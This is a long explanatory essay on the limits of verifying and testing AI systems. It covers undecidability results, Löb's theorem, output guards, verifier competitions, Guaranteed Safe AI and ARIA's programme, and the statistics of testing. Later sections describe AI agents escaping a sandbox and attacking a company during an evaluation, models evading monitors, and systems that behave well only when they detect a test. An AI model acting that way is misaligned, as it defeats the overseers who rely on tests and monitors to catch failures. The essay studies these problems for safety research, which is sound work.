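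Transformers can be even harder to verify. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), Bergsträßer and colleagues studied an idealised kind in which each attention step picks out a single position in the text, whereas real models blend many. Deciding whether two such transformers accept exactly the same texts, of any length, is EXPSPACE-complete. In the worst case, the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the transformers, which rules out a fast general method even if P = NP. The difficulty is connected with how compact these transformers are. A finite automaton, a much simpler kind of machine, may have to be doubly exponentially larger to recognise the same texts. The paper also cites a 2026 proof that verification is undecidable for transformers with softmax attention, which blends positions, if the precision of their numbers has no upper limit, as it does in real models.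 Bergsträßer and colleagues treat their result as a challenge to try existing verification techniques on transformers.

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) applies results of this kind to any precise definition of good behaviour over all inputs. The result is that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where tractable means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size. A verifier can still be sound and complete if it may take exponential time, sound and tractable if it may withhold approval from good systems, and complete and tractable if it approves everything. Agarwal relies on Rice's theorem for systems that can carry out any computation, but acknowledges that language models with a fixed context length and finite precision are not in that class. For them, the obstacle is NP-hardness.

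Agarwal gives a separate argument from the fact that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs. Suppose a system answers yes to every number above a threshold, and is acceptable if the threshold is at most 0.05. A tester can distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06 only by trying a number between them, but a verifier that can read the system's file can look the threshold up. The argument therefore limits testing from outside but not analysis of the weights. The three-way conflict doesn't depend on this argument, because it follows from the hardness results.

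*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a June preprint, derives the same conflict without relying on sampling. It argues that checking complex specifications can be intractable even for one finite system, and undecidable for all finite systems together.

All these hardness results describe worst cases, as Großmann stresses, and how the effort grows with size. They don't determine how long it takes to verify a particular network. Programs that solve logic puzzles routinely handle practical examples with many thousands of variables, but they can fail on a much smaller puzzle constructed to be difficult.

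### Systems that modify themselves

If a system can rewrite itself, a safety certificate for its current version may not apply to the next. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that turns each version's program into the next. For certain rules, he proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its safety status will be the same after the next step. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status. He concludes that even when a system is known to be safe now, no algorithm can determine whether its next version will be, and that lasting certificates are available only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute.

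His example doesn't support this conclusion. In it, a program is "safe" if it produces an output for every input, and the rule removes every output except possibly one. The next version is therefore never safe, which anybody can predict. Whether the *present* version is safe is undecidable, but he takes the answer as known.

A better example supports part of the claim. Suppose the present version runs M on w in isolation and prints "done" if M halts. This version is safe whatever M is. Suppose also that the rule produces a next version that runs the present one and cuts the power if "done" appears. The next version is safe only if M never halts on w, so deciding whether it is safe again requires solving the halting problem.

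Some rules of self-modification make future safety undecidable, but others preserve safety however much the system changes. Leela could retrain its network every night for years, and a proven filter would still keep its moves legal as long as the self-modification rule never altered the filter. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem need not apply to a restricted rule, but he regards the restriction as a loss of generality. A system that can change everything except its filter is still very general, though.

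### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Yampolskiy has suggested that every generation of a self-improving system should ideally produce a proof of its safety for outsiders to examine. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle for a system that itself relies on such proofs.

Write T for the axioms and rules in which the system reasons, and suppose that it takes an action only if T proves the action safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that finds proofs much faster but follows the same rule with the same T. It can't go through the successor's future actions one by one, because a system that could predict them all would already be as capable as the successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares later made this the centre of their work on the problem. The system needs a general argument instead:

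1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. So every action that the successor takes will be safe.

Step 2 looks like a formality, but a system that reasons in T can't generally prove it. Let $\Box S$ stand for "T proves $S$". Löb's theorem, from 1955, is that

$$\text{if T proves } (\Box S \rightarrow S), \text{ then T proves } S.$$

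T can therefore prove "if T proves this action safe, it is safe" only for actions that T can already prove safe. Brcic and Yampolskiy state the theorem informally as saying that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness.

The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves $\Box S \rightarrow S$, and add to T the assumption that $S$ is false. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove $S$. But if T doesn't prove $S$, then adding "$S$ is false" to T causes no contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's result it must be inconsistent. T therefore contradicts "$S$ is false", so T proves $S$.

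One partial way around the obstacle is for a system to trust a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. For example, T₁ can be a theory T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ can extend T₁ in the same way, and so on up to T₁₀. A system that reasons in T₁₀ can hand over to one that uses T₉, and so on, but the weaker theories run out after ten generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a method in which the theory contains an unspecified number, and a system trusts its successor's proofs only with that number lowered by one. Every generation can then use the same theory, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds only up to a limit set by the number. Other researchers have tried replacing certainty with high probability.

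The system may also be able to avoid relying on its successor's reasoning. If the successor's actions must pass through a simple filter, the system can prove directly that the filter works, as it would for any other program, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this. The problem also doesn't arise in this form for today's language models, which don't choose their actions by proving theorems.

### Verifiers that may refuse

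A sound verifier doesn't have to approve every safe program. It can require each program to come with a proof that it can check, and reject the Goldbach program until mathematicians settle the conjecture. Such a verifier rejects some safe programs, but it need not rule out any safe *behaviour*. Any program M can be given a guard that examines each output before it takes effect and replaces forbidden outputs with harmless ones. If M is safe, the guard never intervenes, and the guarded program does exactly what M does. As with the filter on Leela's moves, the verifier has to check only the guard.

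This works only if the guard can recognise a forbidden output in time and always has a harmless substitute. A command to cut the power is easy to recognise, but an output that would eventually harm people through a long chain of consequences is harder. There may also be no harmless substitute, for example when a car is moving at full speed. Alfonseca and colleagues object to restricting systems for the sake of verification, because a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change has to take in the state of the world. A guard can work with unlimited inputs, but nobody knows how to write "do no harm" as a test on outputs.

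Gumbau Mezquita argues that only an AGI could adequately supervise another AGI, because a weaker supervisor inspects only a fixed set of cases and misses violations outside it. A guard examines whatever the system actually produces, so it is not limited to a fixed set. If a forbidden act is easy to recognise, the guard can be much less capable than the system it supervises.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) mainly proposes designing systems so that people can check them. Melo and colleagues accept that alignment is undecidable for an arbitrary AI system, but argue that developers could build systems from parts with proven properties, combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. This would give an unlimited number of provably aligned systems. Their designs include a judge, which works like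 the guard above. They also require the system to halt, since a judge can't assess an output that never arrives.

An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains why this matters for language models. A model might never produce the marker that ends its answer, so developers limit the number of steps to guarantee that it stops. Running the model in a loop, as an agent, removes that guarantee, so the loop needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues admit that a decidable question can still take too long to answer, and that a system that always halts may still be misaligned.

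The number of possible inputs must also be limited, even if the program always halts. For example, a program could receive a number $n$, run M on w for $n$ steps, and cut the power if M has stopped by then. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it is dangerous on some input requires deciding whether M halts on w, which is the halting problem again. In Melo and colleagues' main example, the number of inputs is limited because the network receives a fixed number of bits, $L$, so a checker could in principle try all $2^L$ inputs.

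### Gumbau Mezquita's answer to machines that halt

Gumbau Mezquita concedes that any one finite system is decidable, but argues that a guarantee for an AGI must cover every finite configuration of hardware, because the system may modify itself into any of them. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a statement holds in all finite structures. A finite structure can hold a record of a program's run up to some length, and the program never halts if and only if no such record, however long, shows it halting. An algorithm that could decide what holds in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

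Trakhtenbrot's theorem is correct, but it doesn't rule out what Melo and colleagues propose, which is to build particular systems with fixed limits. A proof about such a system has to cover only what the system can become within those limits. The proof would no longer apply if the system could add memory or remove its own step limit, but then it would not be the kind of system they propose. Keeping a capable system within its limits is a serious engineering problem, which the theorem doesn't address.

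Even a guarantee for every size is sometimes possible. For example, programmers can use a single argument to prove that a sorting program works on lists of any length. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that settles every statement of this kind, but it does not prevent people from proving particular ones.

Gumbau Mezquita's stronger point is that checking even a single finite system may take longer than anyone can wait, as the 300-guest puzzle shows. This is a good objection to trying all $2^L$ inputs, but not to the judge, which only has to assess one output at a time.

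### What the theorems exclude

No single algorithm can accept any program, always finish, and correctly answer a non-trivial yes-or-no question about what the program computes. This also applies to a superhuman verifier if it is a program. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can be both fast and correct for every ReLU network and linear specification. And for any consistent theory with enough arithmetic, there is a safe program that the theory can't prove safe, such as one that searches for a contradiction in the theory and cuts the power if it finds one.

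These limits do not rule out verifiers that may answer "unknown", classes of programs designed to be checkable, or proofs about one particular system. Although no algorithm is right about every program, one of two trivial algorithms, "always answer safe" and "always answer dangerous", is right about any single program, and the difficulty is finding out which.

The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use to illustrate how hard containment would be, is undecidable in general, but people can still make progress one case at a time. The problem is to find which machine with $n$ internal states, started on a blank tape, leaves the most symbols before it stops. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote in 2021, the best known five-state machine left 4,098 symbols after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge,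 settled every five-state machine with a computer-checked proof and confirmed the record. Alfonseca and colleagues note that undecidability means only that no fixed method will keep working as $n$ grows.

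## Proving properties of a particular system

The Busy Beaver Challenge settled its machines one at a time, and engineers have also proved properties of individual pieces of software that people rely on. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof about seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart and controls what each can access. The proof covers about 8,700 lines of C code. It shows that the code does only what the kernel's specification allows, which rules out crashes, among other things.

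Klein's team described the kernel at three levels of detail. For example, the most abstract description requires the kernel to pick some task that is ready to run, the next specifies how it searches for that task, and the C code carries out the search. The team proved that each lower description allows only behaviour that the one above it allows, and a proof-checking program confirmed every step.

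The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler (the program that turns C into machine code) works correctly, that about 600 lines of hand-written low-level code are right, and that the hardware behaves as described. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some versions of the kernel. The assumption about hardware is harder to remove, because a processor is a physical object and any proof has to use a description of it. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that steals data by measuring how long a processor's operations take. A proof whose description of the hardware leaves out timing can't rule out such an attack.

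Xavier Leroy's CompCert, also described in 2009, is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program should. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested compilers on randomly generated programs and found more than 300 previously unknown bugs. The few they found in CompCert were in parts the proof didn't cover. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, reports that verified components such as seL4 also withstood attacks by professional hackers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

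Both proofs were possible because people had designed the software and could write down what each part was for. Klein's team also changed the kernel to make it easier to prove correct, for example by preventing interruptions during most of its operations. Nobody has such a design for a trained network, so a verifier usually has to start from the arithmetic the network performs.

### Bounds and cases

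Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x_1-x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,x_2-x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose the specification requires $y$ never to exceed 1.5. Since $x_1-x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, the interval method gives $h_1$ and $h_2$ each a range of 0 to 1. Adding them gives $y$ a range of 0 to 2, which is too wide to prove the specification. The method again ignores how the neurons are related, in this case that $h_1$ and $h_2$ can't both be positive.

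Splitting the problem into cases fixes this:

- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1.
- If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $y = x_2 - x_1$, which is also at most 1.

So $y$ never exceeds 1, and the network meets the specification. The bound is exact, because the inputs 1 and 0 give an output of 1. Those inputs are also a counterexample to a stricter specification, such as $y \le 0.9$.

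Each neuron that can be zero or positive can double the number of cases to check. Verifiers therefore start with bounds that are quick to compute, split the problem into cases only where these are too loose, and drop a case as soon as its bounds settle it. This method is called branch and bound.

Better cheap bounds also reduce the splitting. For any $z$ between −1 and 1, $\max(0,z)$ is at most $\tfrac12(z+1)$, so

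$$y \;\le\; \tfrac12(x_1-x_2+1) + \tfrac12(x_2-x_1+1) \;=\; 1$$

This proves the exact bound without splitting the problem into cases. The straight lines show how each neuron depends on the inputs, so the inputs cancel when the verifier adds the two neurons. In larger networks the lines are usually too loose somewhere, so the verifier still has to split into cases.

Restricting the inputs helps too. If $x_1$ is at least 0.8 and $x_2$ is at most 0.2, then $h_2$ is always zero and the proof doesn't need to be split into cases. This is one reason so many specifications for networks concern small changes to a single input.

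### What the verifier competitions reach

Researchers compare these tools at an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools have converged on line bounds combined with branch and bound. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493 properties in the main track and found violations of another 1,082. Some of the networks are in this table:

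| Network's task | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping control systems safe | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Safety conditions hold for every state in a bounded space |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | Turn advice obeys stated rules |
| Recognising pictures (small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Label survives a tiny change to the pixels |
| Recognising photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | Label survives changes to one or more pixels |

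The tools have improved a great deal. When researchers first verified the aircraft networks, some proofs took days and others never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each proof.

However, the properties get narrower as the networks get larger. For the control systems, a proof covers every state the designers allow for. For the photographs, it covers slightly altered versions of one picture, and it doesn't show that the original label was right. In another benchmark, a robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. A network may also appear in the competition without having any of its properties proved, because tools can run out of time.

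The small transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with another to make verification easier. Even on unaltered pictures, the transformers were right only about 60% of the time. The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, an open language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16. The next VNN-COMP was scheduled for July 2026, so the 2025 results may no longer be the best.

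In one benchmark, the property to be proved is closer to what people want from a chatbot. The chatbot should recognise when a user asks whether it is human. A language model turns each question into a list of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters uses the list to decide whether the user is asking this. Verifiers try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in a box that contains the known paraphrases of a question. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a new paraphrase could fall outside the box.

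Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers counted 62 incorrect or unsupported results in the main track, 55 of them from a tool that samples inputs and doesn't guarantee soundness. The same input sometimes violated a specification on one computer and met it on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. When the organisers allowed for rounding errors of up to one millionth in checking violations, the count rose from 62 to 495. They hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

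### Shorter proofs from understanding

Verifiers that start from the arithmetic don't use what people have learned about how a network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to use this knowledge. They trained 151 very small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the transformers were right for 99.92% of sequences. A computer can prove this accuracy by trying all 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible sequences, but adding a fifth number would multiply the number of sequences by 64.

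Each transformer has a single attention head, which determines how much each number in the sequence contributes to the output. The researchers found that a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and that the head then copies what it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so a proof can check sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and use them to bound the rest. An even shorter proof uses more of the interpretation and checks less.

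| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences of at most three different numbers | about 34 million | at least 95.3% |
| Use more of the interpretation | about 2 million | at least 70.2% |

Understanding the network made the proof about four million times shorter and loosened the proven bound by less than five percentage points. The next step shortened the proof much less and loosened the bound by 25 points. Across 102 ways of constructing such proofs, shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more faithful interpretations gave tighter bounds.

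The obstacle was the part of the network that the interpretation left out. In the matrix that sets the attention, one pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next, and the remainder looks like noise. In practice the noise has little effect, because errors in different places mostly cancel. But unless the cancellation can be proved, a bound must cover the worst combination of errors. A hundred random errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10 in size, but the worst case is 100. One crude bound on the noise reduced the proved accuracy to almost zero. Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless errors", and it should get worse in networks with many layers.

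Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method later in 2024 to small networks that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. Their proof ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. A better explanation should give a shorter proof or a tighter bound, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a way to grade explanations, which is a stricter test than asking whether a description sounds plausible.

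These tasks were unusually easy to specify. "Output the largest number" is a complete specification, but nobody has a complete specification of a good conversation. A bound on average accuracy is also a weak safety guarantee, because a bound of 95.3% allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers and doesn't identify which inputs would produce them.

### Guaranteed safe AI

As with the filter on Leela's moves, people may be able to prove something about what a system produces without understanding its insides. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components for this:

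- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof that the system, or its output, meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee can be a plain yes or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a related proposal in 2023. They expected that advanced AI systems would find proofs that people couldn't, and that simple programs people trust would check those proofs.

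Suppose an untrusted superhuman system has to write a rule for the gates of a reservoir. The specification requires the water to stay between 10 and 90 cm above a fixed mark. In the world model, rain and rivers can add anywhere from 2 to 5 cm an hour. The system proposes releasing 5 cm an hour when the level is at least 50 cm and 2 cm an hour otherwise.

It also supplies a proof. If the level starts between 47 and 53, it stays there:

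| Level | Release | Change in an hour | Next level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 to 53 | 5 | −3 to 0 | 47 to 53 |
| 47 to just under 50 | 2 | 0 to +3 | 47 to just under 53 |

If the level is in the range now, it will still be in the range an hour later, and so on forever. A person can check this proof in a minute. A real reservoir would need a much longer proof, but a simple program could still check it, even if the proof was very hard to find.

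People don't have to trust the system that wrote the rule, but they do have to trust that the inflow stays between 2 and 5, that the gates release what the rule requires, that the permitted levels are right and that the checker has no bugs. Ammann makes the same point about verification in general, that trust rests mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Trusting these few statements is an improvement over trusting the system, because people can read and dispute them more easily than a trillion parameters.

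It also makes omissions more dangerous. The specification doesn't mention the valley below the dam, so a hostile system could look for a rule that passes the check but floods a campsite there. A human engineer with the same specification would probably avoid this without being told. People can reduce the risk by giving the system less freedom, for example by writing the rule themselves and asking the system only for the level at which the rule should switch.

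### An incomplete model of the world

Critics of the proposal doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes one of them, Andrew Dickson, who argues that proofs will cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He cites the landing of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had guaranteed that the onboard software was free of certain faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely.

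The reply is that a model has to be true, but it doesn't have to be detailed. The reservoir model's range of 2 to 5 cm can be correct even though nobody knows tomorrow's inflow. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way, by allowing for a set of things they might do.

However, a range wide enough to be true may be too wide to be useful. If the inflow could stay at 8 cm an hour and the gates could release only 5, no rule would keep the water below 90 forever, and the verifier would have to reject every plan. Long records may give engineers a useful range for a river, but nobody has comparable records of how a country would respond to a new kind of AI system, so Dickson's objection is much stronger for such questions.

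Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so good models must be possible. This doesn't show that people could obtain a good model they can audit. Also, a plan only has to work for the events that actually happen, and the system can correct it along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every course of events that the model allows.

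They are right that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Their framework can also include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most $\varepsilon$ in each of $n$ steps, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If the chance of an error is one in 10,000 each hour, the chance of running without error is 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year, even if the proof itself is perfect.

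### Harms that resist specification

Harmful advice from a chatbot is harder to specify than the water level in a reservoir, because whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do next, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. Checking this would require a reliable way to find out what a network believes, which is again a problem of interpretation.

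A measurable substitute can work until a capable system optimises for it. If the specification counts complaints, a system could lower the count by reducing harm or by discouraging people from complaining. Learning the specification from human behaviour doesn't avoid this problem because, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, most kinds of data fit several accounts of what people want, however much data there is.

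They also suggest a formal specification that uses neural networks to recognise concepts nobody can define precisely, such as a person being in danger. A proof could then show that the system never does anything the networks would classify as dangerous. But any mistakes the networks make would also be mistakes in the specification, and a capable system might find them.

The best reply is to prove narrower properties. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Proving this requires a list of forbidden sequences and a way to check against it, whereas proving that the machine never makes anything harmful would require a model of human biology. The narrower proof wouldn't stop someone from making a pathogen that isn't on the list, but it would still be worth having. Some harms may have no narrow specification. It is hard to think of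 one for misleading people, because true statements can mislead too.

### Facts that change after the proof

The assumptions behind a valid proof can become false over time. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people might drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would make earlier evidence about safety unreliable. Assumptions about a reservoir can also become false if its gates rust or its rivers change.

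One response is to approve a system only for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless somebody verifies it again. This makes the proof easier, but doesn't by itself make the system safer. For the reservoir with a one in 10,000 chance of error each hour, 365 daily guarantees still give only a 42% chance of a year without error. Renewing the guarantee helps only if people use the time between renewals to correct the model.

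A runtime monitor can detect when the model has failed. If a storm adds 8 cm an hour, the monitor can detect within the first hour that inflow has exceeded 5. Even if the level was already at 53, the reservoir would take more than 12 hours to pass 90, which gives an operator time to open an emergency channel. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design that builds on this, in which a capable controller runs the system and a simpler one serves as backup. The verifier has to show only that the simpler controller could still take over safely after the next two steps.

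A monitor, like a guard on a program's outputs, has to detect problems in time and needs a safe fallback. It doesn't help much with harm that is irreversible by the time anyone can measure it, such as the release of dangerous information.

### The cost of a proof

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools, or more than two person-years per thousand lines of code. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line program for biologists, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. At seL4's rate, verifying that much code would take about 37 person-years.

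Ammann expects AI systems to close this gap by writing the proofs as well as the programs. This is plausible for software, because an untrusted system can attempt a proof thousands of times and a small checker can reject every failure. Dalrymple and colleagues hope for similar progress with physical systems. A network can learn a certificate for such a system, like the range of 47 to 53 for the reservoir, that is hard to find but much easier to check. People could also reuse a world model for many plans, which would spread the effort of building it.

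The other objections would matter more if proofs were easier to produce. If AI systems can prove almost anything that follows from a model and a specification, people will spend most of their effort deciding whether the model is true and the specification is what they want. AI systems can help by looking for counterexamples and hidden assumptions, but no proof checker can confirm that they have found them all.

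### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. ARIA originally planned to use advanced AI in areas such as energy and supply chains, with a "gatekeeper" that would allow only actions with mathematical guarantees. It hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

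ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the agency has since stopped funding specialised AI systems for this purpose, because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof instead. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main applications to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

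In her May 2026 plan, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. It provides £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. Existing projects on physical systems, including one on the supply of medicines, continue. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

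ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress, so the change isn't evidence that proofs about physical systems had failed. As a result, most of the new applications are in software, where seL4 and CompCert had already shown that proof can work. The harder part of the proposal, an untrusted general system acting in the physical world under a guarantee, still lacks a large demonstration.

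## What testing can and cannot establish

Nobody can yet prove much about a general AI system, so its developers rely mainly on testing. A single failure shows that the system can fail, but a long run without failures does not prove that it won't. How much such a run does show depends on how well the tests represent real use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each use with an unknown probability $p$, and testers run it $n$ times without a failure. If the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. A common convention is to reject any value of $p$ that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

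$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a system that people use 100 million times a day.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day within that bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | about 3% | 3 million |
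| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the true number of failures may be zero. But a developer can't tell from 10,000 clean tests whether a system never fails or fails 30,000 times a day. That many failures would be tolerable if they were wrong dates in history essays, but not if they were deleted databases. Großmann makes the same point about alignment, that even rare failures can add up to a substantial risk at large scale.

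The bound also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p/2)^n$ and the bound doubles to $6/n$. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios, each reworded 100 times, and the system treats all versions of a scenario alike, the testers have in effect run only 100 tests.

### Failure rates too low to measure

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published a paper on life-critical software, such as airliner flight controls. A typical requirement for such software is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 342 years.

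Butler and Finelli also considered ways around the problem. One is to have separate teams write two versions of a program, so that one can take over if the other fails. If the failures are independent, engineers can measure each version's failure rate and multiply the two rates to find how often both fail together. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together once in 10 billion hours.

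The multiplication is valid only if the two versions fail independently. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers wrote the same program separately, and the versions failed together far more often than independent failures would. If 1% of one version's failures also defeat the other, the pair in the example fails once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than the multiplication gives. Finding out whether the overlap is small enough would take about as much testing as the engineers had hoped to avoid.

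AI developers face this problem when they combine safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others can prevent harm or alert somebody. Using several layers is sensible. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment) alone. But developers cannot multiply the layers' failure rates to show that the chance of them all failing is tiny, because a model that is good at escaping sandboxes may also be good at evading monitors.

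### Tests that differ from use

The rule of three applies only if the tests are a random sample of the conditions of use. Testers can roughly achieve this for a chess program, but a general system's conditions of use are harder to sample because people give it tasks that nobody planned for.

Suppose 9,990 of the 10,000 clean tests were short questions and ten were tasks that took the system a whole day. Ten clean tests on long tasks are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% on such tasks. If users give the system mostly long tasks, the bound of 3 in 10,000 does not apply to their use.

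OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees began using a model built for long-running tasks, it failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured. The company paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. OpenAI found that improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in real use, which is good evidence that they resembled real use better than the old tests did. However, OpenAI wrote them after the failures had occurred. A developer who releases a system gradually can repeat this cycle, as long as people can recover from the early failures.

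Tests also go out of date as systems become more capable, because people give better systems longer tasks and more access. Some users also look for failures on purpose. A prompt that defeats the safeguards might make up one in 10 billion ordinary requests, so random testing will almost certainly miss it, but anyone who finds it can use it repeatedly. Developers therefore hire people to attack the system, which is called red-teaming. Red-teaming finds faults that random tests miss, but it gives no bound like $3/n$, because the attacks are not a random sample.

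### Systems that behave differently under test

A machine can behave differently in a test than in normal use, unlike a bridge, which carries a test load the same way it carries traffic. It emerged in 2015 that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and reduced emissions while it ran. On the road, their emissions could be up to 40 times the legal limit. Repeating the official test would only have increased confidence that the cars were clean.

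Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately, but a trained network can learn it without anyone intending it, if training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests. A system shows evaluation awareness when its behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. The system doesn't need a concept of a test or any wish to deceive.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyzes how evaluation awareness affects the evidence from tests. The paper defines each hypothesis $\theta$ about a system as a complete account of how it behaves in every possible interaction, so "it is honest everywhere" and "it is honest only when the prompt looks like a test" are different hypotheses.

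An evaluation regime $E$ is a fixed testing procedure, which can produce only a finite set of interactions, $\mathcal{H}_E$. The signal $z$ is any information available to the system that is correlated with being tested, such as the formatting of the questions. A hypothesis then determines a probability

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$$

for each action $a$, given the interaction so far, $h$, and the signal. If two hypotheses give every possible set of test results the same probability, the tests can't separate them. All the hypotheses that the tests can't separate from the true one form what Santos-Grueiro calls the indistinguishability set.

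His theorem has three conditions:

1. The testers observe behaviour only in the finite set $\mathcal{H}_E$.
2. The hypotheses under consideration include some in which behaviour depends on the signal.
3. Two of the hypotheses agree on everything in $\mathcal{H}_E$ and differ somewhere outside it.

No test within the regime can then tell those two hypotheses apart. The probability of a particular test record is the product of the probabilities of each of the testers' moves and each of the system's replies, averaged over the possible signals. Every reply has the same probability under both hypotheses, so the whole record does too, and any verdict based on the record is equally likely under both.

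The conclusion follows almost entirely from the third condition, which comes close to assuming it. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility. The conclusion would hold even without a signal, since a system could misbehave in response to one question that nobody ever asks, and no finite test would reveal it. But that case is mostly harmless, because random sampling from real use would bound the share of such questions at about $3/n$. A signal removes that protection, because the system can misbehave in most of its real use and still pass any number of tests that contain the signal.

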